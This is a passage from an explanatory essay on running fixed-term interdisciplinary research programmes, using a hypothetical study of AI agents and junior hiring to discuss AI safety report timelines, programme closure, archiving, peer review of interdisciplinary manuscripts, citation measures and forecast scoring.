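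An interim report appeared in May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit and in time for the next one in Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025, almost 15 months after Bletchley. The second came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026). The summits set deadlines the writers couldn't easily move.

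A yearly report was too slow for some of the evidence. The first edition closed to new material on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. His team published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, before the second edition.

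The report's influence is uncertain. Two weeks after the second edition, the newsletter Dear Hueman's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Capabilities Outpacing Safeguards* (2026) complained that the report had produced a few policy blog posts and no front-page headlines. This is one writer's impression, and officials could have used the report without press coverage. A more basic limitation is that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the report. Leaving them out probably makes the report easier for many governments to support, but a ministry still has to work out what the evidence means for its own budget.

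The United Nations created a second international panel on the subject in August 2025, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report covering seven domains, including the economy, on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Two panels can reach different governments and cover different subjects, but they may ask the same experts to review much of the same research.

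The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Reviewing the literature faster solves only part of this problem. The International AI Safety Report mostly synthesises existing research, so a ministry can't use it to find out how AI agents have affected junior hiring if nobody has analysed the payroll records. The interim report could be published within six months partly because it didn't require collecting data.

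### Six-month sprints at Cambridge

A short programme can also produce something new, although usually on a smaller scale. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, gives teams up to £25,000 and help from machine-learning engineers to build a prototype in six months. Its first eight teams worked on problems including brain tumour surgery, crop disease and housing planning.

ai@cam's *AI-deas Sprint Programme Call 2026* (2026) sets out the timetable for a second group. Applications closed on 14 September, shortlisted teams were due to pitch on 5 October, and the work runs from November 2026 to April 2027. Teams use the first month to form and define the problem, report on their progress in the third, and demonstrate a prototype in the sixth. That makes about seven and a half months from the application deadline to the end.

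The sprints are quick partly because ai@cam wants applicants to already have promising research, a clear user and a realistic plan for obtaining data. The teams also build AI tools rather than study AI's effects, and a prototype can impress an audience in month six without anyone knowing whether it helps patients or farmers. Majumdar and colleagues cite a finding that 72 per cent of projects applying AI to social problems never get beyond research and development.

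The format could still suit the first stage of a study of junior hiring, in which an economist and a computer scientist try out their method on one occupation. At the postdoctoral salary of £60,000 assumed earlier, £25,000 would pay for only five months of one person's time, so the two researchers' departments would have to contribute the rest. An estimate for the whole labour market would need a larger grant.

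### Options at the end date

When a programme reaches its end date, the funder can close it, renew it once, move its work into existing departments or try to turn it into a lasting field. Closure should be the default, because the other options cost money that could fund research on a new question.

| Option | Test |
|---|---|
| Close | The user has the answer, or the decision has passed, and no other dated decision needs the team |
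| Renew once | A named user needs a further result by a set date, and the team has met most of its earlier deadlines |
| Move into existing departments | The question will last, and a department will pay for a post or doctoral places from its own budget |
| Convert into a lasting field | Several universities will pay for posts, and researchers who never had the programme's money use its methods |

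The tobacco centres are an argument for renewal, because a funder that had closed them after two years would have paid to set them up and missed most of the results. But a productive team's next result may not affect any pending decision. If the ministry has set its budget and doesn't plan to revisit the decision, more papers on junior hiring are better funded by an ordinary grant than by renewing the team.

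A team seeking a second renewal should have to compete with proposals from other teams. Otherwise the programme could become a permanent centre without anyone deciding that it should.

Moving work on a question into a department makes sense once one discipline can continue it alone. After the team has tested a method for measuring junior hiring, an economics department could repeat the estimate every year and buy new tests of AI agents from outside. Spending its own money shows a department's commitment better than a letter of support, which costs it nothing. If only the sociologists want to continue, the interviews can move to sociology and the payroll analysis can end.

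The test for a lasting field is deliberately hard to pass. A programme's members will cite each other and keep using their own methods anyway, so their activity is weak evidence of wider demand. It would be stronger evidence if economists and sociologists elsewhere used the team's tests to study schools or hospitals. Operational research and the Arizona nanotechnology centre both outlasted their original problems because their methods were useful for other problems.

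Members of a lasting field can keep their own professions. Cushing and colleagues discuss a survey of librarians, archivists and museum curators, who often worked together although they didn't regard their roles as similar. Those who saw the differences considered them a reason to collaborate, because they could learn more. In a study of five merged institutions in Australia and New Zealand, staff communicated better after the mergers. But people tended to retreat into their own professions if they thought the purpose was to cut jobs or satisfy a bureaucracy. A university that merged economists and sociologists into a new department to save money might get the same reaction.

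The team shouldn't make the final decision on whether to close, because its members' jobs may depend on it. The AGING Initiative's account of its first three years, for example, is subtitled "a call for sustained support for team science networks". Such an appeal may be justified, but the funder needs a view from someone with less at stake. A small panel could include the official who used the results and an outside researcher from each main discipline. It should decide at least three months before the end, while staff have time to find other work.

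The panel will need more than a list of papers to judge the team. The National Academies want funders to require an evaluation plan that also covers how well the team worked together and what its members gained. For the junior-hiring study, the panel could ask whether the ministry received a usable estimate on time, whether the economists can now interpret a test of AI agents, and whether the members would work together again. The answers would help it distinguish a weak team from a good one whose question had become outdated.

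### What to keep

A programme can close successfully and still lose most of the records later researchers would need. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) studied how multi-institution collaborations keep their records. It found that scientists tend to keep documents only while they are useful to them, and that people can easily neglect, forget or destroy the records once an experiment is over. Some important institutions had no archive programme, and most administrators didn't consider a collaboration's records their responsibility.

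For this reason the funder should name a custodian in the original grant and set aside money for the work. A university library or national data archive is a safer choice than the lead investigator's department, since the investigator may leave. The junior-hiring study would have four kinds of material to preserve:

- **Payroll data.** Employers or a statistics office may require the team to delete its copy. The archive should then hold the code, the exact definition of each variable and the data agreement, so that another team can apply for the same records and repeat the analysis.
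- **Tests of AI agents.** Developers withdraw old models, which makes some tests impossible to repeat. The team should save the tasks, scoring rules, model versions and settings, and also the agents' full answers, so that later researchers can score them again by a different standard.
- **Interviews.** Future use depends on consent, and the team has to ask for it before the interview. The archive should hold the full transcripts as well as the team's summary of them.
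- **Decisions.** A short log should record why the team chose one definition of an entry-level job over another, which data it rejected and where its members disagreed. Without it, a later team could mistake a compromise made in a hurry for an established standard.

The researchers also leave with skills that can't be archived, such as knowing which official can approve access to payroll records or which results from an AI agent look suspiciously good. Early-career researchers led eight of the AGING Initiative's 13 funded pilot projects. If such people leave research as soon as the funding ends, the field loses much of that experience. A funder can keep in touch with former members and pay them for a few days' advice when a similar question comes up, which costs far less than keeping a team together between questions.

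Before the last contracts end, someone from outside the team should try to reproduce one of its main figures using only the archive and the data access the agreement allows. If the attempt fails, the people who know what is missing can still supply it.

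## Publishing the work and reading its citations

A mixed team can report to a ministry without publishing in a journal, but its members need articles for their careers, and other researchers need a full account of the methods to check or reuse them. The team therefore has to get its work through peer review, and a funder has to decide how much weight to give later citations.

### How journals treat interdisciplinary manuscripts

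Most studies of interdisciplinary publishing cover only accepted papers. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) also covers rejected ones, using data on 128,950 manuscripts submitted between 2018 and 2022 to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals in the physical sciences and engineering.

They scored the breadth of each manuscript's topic with software that assigns fields such as physics or biology from the title and abstract. They scored the breadth of its knowledge base from the fields of the works it cited. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and rise with the number of fields, the evenness of the mix and the distance between the fields. A paper about AI, hiring and family life could score high on topic but low on knowledge base if it cited only economists, and a paper with a narrow question about wages could do the reverse if it cited computer scientists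 and sociologists as well as economists.

Each additional standard deviation of breadth in a paper's references was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the breadth of its topic was associated with a 1.2 point lower chance. Individual reviews followed the same pattern, as favourable recommendations were 0.7 points more likely for broader references and 0.4 points less likely for broader topics. These figures are adjusted for the journal, the year, the length of the reference list and the authors' earlier publications and citations.

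The differences are small. The journals accepted 33 per cent of all submissions, so a typical manuscript with a broader topic would have had about a 32 per cent chance of acceptance.

*Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Misha Teplitskiy's explanation that a broad topic may have to please several audiences, while broad references may reflect a larger pool of information. References are also easier to change than a topic. An economist can add ten computer science papers to a bibliography in an afternoon, so a broad reference list is weak evidence that anyone has combined the two subjects.

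The two kinds of breadth also interact. In the fullest model that Xiang and colleagues fitted,

change in log-odds of acceptance = −0.096T + 0.102R + 0.042TR

Here T and R are the breadth of the topic and of the references, in standard deviations above the average, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of acceptance. If both are one standard deviation above average, the sum is 0.048, which raises the chance of acceptance by about one percentage point. If the topic is one standard deviation broader than average and the references one narrower, the sum is −0.240, which lowers the chance by about five points. A team should therefore not promise an account of AI and society in its title and then cite only economists. The penalty for a broad topic shrinks as the references broaden, but on these figures it reaches zero only when they are about 2.3 standard deviations broader than average.

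Both kinds of breadth went with a higher chance of acceptance in the 28 of the 62 journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, and with a lower chance in the other 34. Reviewers for those 34 still tended to favour broad references, so a specialist journal's editor may reject a widely citing paper that its reviewers liked.

The penalty could be larger than measured, for two reasons. First, Xiang and colleagues could score a rejected manuscript only if it later appeared elsewhere, for instance as a preprint (a version posted online before peer review), so accepted papers make up 53.5 per cent of their sample. If broad papers were especially likely never to appear after a rejection, the true topic penalty is larger. Second, the journals published little that combined the physical and social sciences. A study of hiring that combines economics, computing and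 sociology might meet more resistance than one that combines physics and materials science.

An earlier study found no sign that reviewers delay interdisciplinary work. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) describes research by Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko on 854 scientists at American centres that work with industry. For 711 of the scientists' articles in two journals, time under review had almost no correlation with interdisciplinarity (r = 0.04). Among their preprints, those that journals eventually published were more interdisciplinary than those still unpublished, but the difference disappeared when the comparison covered only authors with one preprint of each kind.

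Researchers' own accounts are more negative. *Not real or too soft?* (2025) surveyed people who do interdisciplinary research on software engineering. Respondents described reviewers who lacked the expertise to judge their papers or who called the subject irrelevant to the field. They advised others to focus narrowly on what a paper contributes to the journal's own subject and to choose a lead author from that subject. These complaints are compatible with the small penalties in the physics data, since researchers who publish within a single discipline also complain about reviewers.

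### Choosing a journal or founding one

A mixed team can act on these findings straight away. Its economist can lead a paper on the payroll analysis for an economics journal, framing it around a question that labour economists recognise and citing the computer scientists' tests. The computer scientists can publish those tests at a computing conference. The team can then send a joint paper to a multidisciplinary journal. This also gives early-career members the single-discipline papers they need for their next job.

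However, a reader who wants the whole answer has to find three papers, and an economics referee may ask the team to remove the interviews that explain the payroll figures.

A new discipline would solve this problem by creating a journal that covers the whole subject. The better results at interdisciplinary journals suggest that such a journal would help. But universities don't need to found a discipline to get one. Institute of Physics Publishing already runs 28 broad journals, and the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* came from people connected with a fixed-term nanotechnology centre. A new journal also may not stay broad, as the growing share of psychologists in *Cognitive Science* shows.

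New journals also start without a reputation. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) compared innovation studies, which draws on many disciplines, with business and management to examine the bias that arises when evaluators judge research by lists of top journals. If an economics department counts only articles in its preferred journals, an article in the *Journal of AI-Impact Research* would do little to help an economist get promoted, however good its reviewers were.

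### Variety, balance and disparity

Once a paper is in print, researchers usually measure its influence by counting citations. Whether interdisciplinary papers get more of them depends partly on what "interdisciplinary" means. Studies commonly separate three components, which they calculate from a paper's reference list:

- **Variety** is the number of fields, n, in the list.
- **Balance** is how evenly the references are spread across those fields. One formula is −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)/ln n, where pᵢ is the share of references in field i. It equals 1 when every field has the same share.
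- **Disparity** is the average distance between the fields. The distance between two fields, dᵢⱼ, is near 0 if their papers cite similar literature and near 1 if they cite entirely different literature.

Rao-Stirling diversity is a combined score that adds up pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of different fields, counting each pair in both directions. Xiang and colleagues used an equivalent formula.

Suppose the junior-hiring team writes a paper with 20 references, ten to economics, six to computing and four to sociology. Let the distances be 0.8 between economics and computing, 0.4 between economics and sociology, and 0.9 between computing and sociology. The table compares this list with one that is mostly economics and with one that replaces computing with management, which is closer to the other two fields (0.3 from economics and 0.35 from sociology). All the distances are invented.

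| References | Variety | Balance | Disparity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 economics, 6 computing, 4 sociology | 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 16 economics, 2 computing, 2 sociology | 3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 10 economics, 6 management, 4 sociology | 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

One reference to a law journal would raise variety to four. The mostly-economics list and the management list have the same combined score, although the first has a few references to a distant field and the second has many to a near one. If readers reward one of these citation patterns and ignore the other, a study that uses only the combined score could miss the difference.

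### What the citation studies found

*Interdisciplinarity and Impact* (Wang, Thijs and Glänzel, 2015) followed 646,669 articles from 2001 and compared papers within the same journal. For each standard deviation increase, citations over 13 years were 1.5 per cent higher for variety, 5.8 per cent higher for disparity and 2.5 per cent lower for balance.

Over the first three years, by contrast, variety was associated with about 1.3 per cent fewer citations and disparity with about 2.4 per cent fewer, while balance made no clear difference. Papers that drew on many distant fields received few citations at first but caught up later. Balanced papers collected most of their citations early.

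Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, counted citations over five years for 62,408 papers in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and a branch of physics. Variety was associated with more citations, and balance and disparity with fewer. A score combining all three had no significant relationship with citations. The most cited papers in the sample tended to draw mainly on one discipline and a little on several neighbouring ones. The researchers call this pattern "proximal" interdisciplinarity.

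Talented researchers might be more inclined to borrow from other fields. To reduce that problem, *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) compared papers by the same person, using 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida. It found all three effects in the same direction as Yegros-Yegros and colleagues did. More balanced papers received fewer citations, but from a wider range of fields. Papers with greater disparity received fewer citations, and from a narrower range of fields.

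Leahey's study of 854 scientists used the combined score and covered their whole careers. A score 0.10 higher, about half the gap between the first two lists in the table, was associated with 9.6 per cent fewer papers (about 45 instead of 50) and 6.2 per cent more citations. The more interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that were highly cited and more that hardly anyone cited.

The lost output seems to come from the difficulty of combining distant fields. When Leahey and her co-authors counted the fields a scientist cited without regard to distance, scientists who cited more fields had slightly higher output. Placing several fields side by side without integrating them did not reduce output either. Working repeatedly with the same people also reduced the loss, which is another reason to recruit team members who already know each other. In separate interviews with 18 humanities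 scholars who had trained in a second discipline, 44 per cent said they had published more slowly.

The largest citation advantage appears in research on the human brain. Petersen, Arroyave and Pavlidis (2023), in *Methods for measuring social and conceptual dimensions of convergence science*, studied 655,386 publications by 9,121 brain scientists. They used subject keywords to classify each paper's topics and departments to classify its authors' disciplines. Papers that fully mixed topics had 11.4 per cent more citations than papers on a single topic (95 per cent confidence interval 6.0 to 16.7). When the authors' disciplines also matched the topics, the advantage grew by another 2.7 per cent.

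However, the 11.4 per cent premium corresponds to a mixing score of 1, which no paper can reach. A paper divided evenly among d topics has a score of (d − 1)/(d + 1), so two topics give one third and five give two thirds. Because the model is linear, the corresponding premiums are about 3.8 and 7.6 per cent.

The extra 2.7 per cent, though small, is the more interesting result for someone assembling a team. Petersen and colleagues found that brain scientists increasingly combined topics without adding people from the relevant disciplines. This is easier than building a mixed team, but it seems to lead to slightly less influential work.

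### Why the results conflict

The length of the citation window explains part of the disagreement. Disparity reduced citations over three years in Wang and colleagues' data and over five years in Yegros-Yegros and colleagues' data, but raised them over 13 years. Variety lowered citations over three years in one study and raised them over five in the other, which the window can't explain unless papers that draw on many fields catch up very quickly.

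The studies also used different measures. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues calculated variety by counting fields. Wang and colleagues used the statistical technique of factor analysis to extract their components from seven overlapping indicators, so their "variety" also reflects how references are distributed across fields. Wang and colleagues held the length of the reference list constant, whereas Yegros-Yegros and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because longer lists naturally contain more fields. Petersen and colleagues measured the topics of the paper itself instead of its references, and a paper about two subjects may cite the literature of only one.

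*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* seems to directly contradict the result on disparity. But it analyzed pairs of disciplines that appear in the same reference list, and it didn't adjust for the number of authors or for international collaboration. A single distant reference could count as a distant combination in that analysis but would barely change the balance of a long list. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that disparity was slightly positively correlated with citations in their own data, but the correlation became negative once they made such adjustments.

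The choice of fields may matter too. Leahey found a larger citation benefit in the life sciences than in electrical engineering. Brain scientists already work with imaging specialists and statisticians, but economists might not read a paper on AI agents as readily as neurologists read one on brain scans.

All of these citation studies also leave out papers that never reached a journal. Suppose 100 single-discipline papers and 100 mixed ones each have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If journals accept the best 50 single-discipline papers but only the best 30 mixed ones, the published papers will average 75 and 85 respectively. Mixed research would appear 13 per cent better, even though the two full groups were equally good overall.

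The penalty in the physics journals was far too small to have this effect. Acceptance rates of 33 and 31.8 per cent would produce an apparent advantage of less than 1 per cent in the same example. The bias could be greater where reviewers are more hostile, or where authors abandon difficult projects before submitting a paper.

The studies agree most closely on the effect of balance. It lowered long-term citations in Wang and colleagues' data, and citations in the other two studies that measured it from references. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* found a similar result for the mix of expertise within teams. Balanced work may be harder to do well, or readers trained in one discipline may fail to see its value. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yegros-Yegros and colleagues could tell which explanation is right.

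A mixed team whose funder rewards citations therefore has an incentive to let one discipline dominate and borrow lightly from the others, even when the question needs equal contributions from economics and computing. Fontana and colleagues found that researchers in Florida whose work was more interdisciplinary tended to win more grants but earn lower salaries, so funders and universities may already be rewarding different things.

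### Whether citations suit urgent work

Citations arrive too late to be used to judge a team that had to answer a question by October 2027. If the team publishes its main article in 2028, a three-year count will end in 2030 and a 13-year count in 2040. The three-year count would also be misleading, because papers that draw on many distant fields tend to gather citations slowly at first.

Even a complete citation count would measure influence only on other researchers. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite research from Colombia which found that work on local problems tended to be the balanced, far-reaching kind that attracts fewer citations. A study of trainee posts in one country's law firms might be very useful to that country's labour ministry but of little interest to economists elsewhere.

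A team can avoid the delay of journal publication by posting a preprint with its full methods on the day the ministry gets its report, and critics can respond within days. The conclusions may change after peer review, however. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared biomedical preprints from early in the pandemic with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2 per cent of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2 per cent of the others, though most of the changes did not alter the main message. This is reassuring, but the comparison left out preprints that no journal published. Downloads are a poor substitute for citations, since an alarming figure on job losses would attract readers whether or not it was right. It is more informative to check whether anyone has reproduced the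 result.

**Use in policy** is closer to what a ministry pays for. *A One Health Evaluation of the University of Copenhagen Research Centre* judged a mixed research centre on antibiotic resistance partly by this measure. New Danish legislation referred directly to the centre's results, its work helped to start European treatment guidelines, and its members gained three seats on a national council. The evaluation listed these among the unexpected outcomes, so an assessment of planned outputs alone could have missed them. A count of joint papers would also have made the centre look less successful, because it had produced many disciplinary papers but only some interdisciplinary ones.

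Counting citations in policy documents is easier than tracing laws, but it can mislead. In *Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic* (2021), Yin, Gao and colleagues found that policy documents on COVID-19 drew heavily on recent, peer-reviewed and highly cited research. Most of the documents that cited science came from intergovernmental bodies such as the World Health Organization, and far fewer came from national governments. A labour ministry might therefore act on a team's estimate without citing it. It might also cite the estimate to defend a decision it had already made. A funder can check for this by comparing the decision with the rule the ministry agreed to before the study.

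**Correct predictions** are evidence that the researchers understood the problem. Suppose the team gives a 70 per cent chance that junior hiring will fall again in 2028. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The team scores 0.09 if hiring falls and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. One forecast proves little, so the team should make perhaps 20, covering different occupations and dates.

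Research experience doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked teams of social scientists to predict trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction for each month of a year. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, were interdisciplinary and used simpler models based on past data. This is modest evidence for mixed teams, although the more successful teams may have differed in other ways.

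AI forecasts can face such a test quickly. The AI Futures Project had to revise its August forecasts in November, but its new evidence was itself an estimate, so the test was less decisive than a comparison with payroll data would be. Forecasts are also harder to test when they influence policy. If the ministry responds to a forecast of falling hiring by subsidising trainees, the subsidy may cause hiring to recover. The team should therefore state what it expects with and without the subsidy.

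### A checklist for a programme and a field

A two-year programme ends before most of its citations arrive, so a funder should judge it mainly by whether its answer was timely, used and correct. A ten-year-old field should also have built a literature and careers that continue without its original funder.

| What to check | Two-year programme | Ten-year field |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the user receive a usable estimate before the decision? | Can its researchers answer new questions faster than a newly assembled team? |
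| Use | Did the user follow the rule agreed beforehand, or explain why not? | Do public bodies that never funded the field rely on its methods? |
| Accuracy | Did later data fall within the range the team gave? | Over many forecasts, have its researchers beaten simple extrapolation? |
| Checking | Has an outsider reproduced the main figure from the archive? | Have independent groups repeated its best-known findings, and have its journals corrected those that failed? |
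| Publication | Are the methods public, and does each early-career member have a paper their own discipline values? | Do its journals have reviewers from all the disciplines the field draws on? |
| Citations | Leave them out of the decision to close or renew | Count them over at least ten years, compare papers of the same age and subject, and check how many disciplines they come from |
| Careers | Did members find or return to suitable posts? | Do its doctoral graduates find permanent posts, including at universities that did not train them? |
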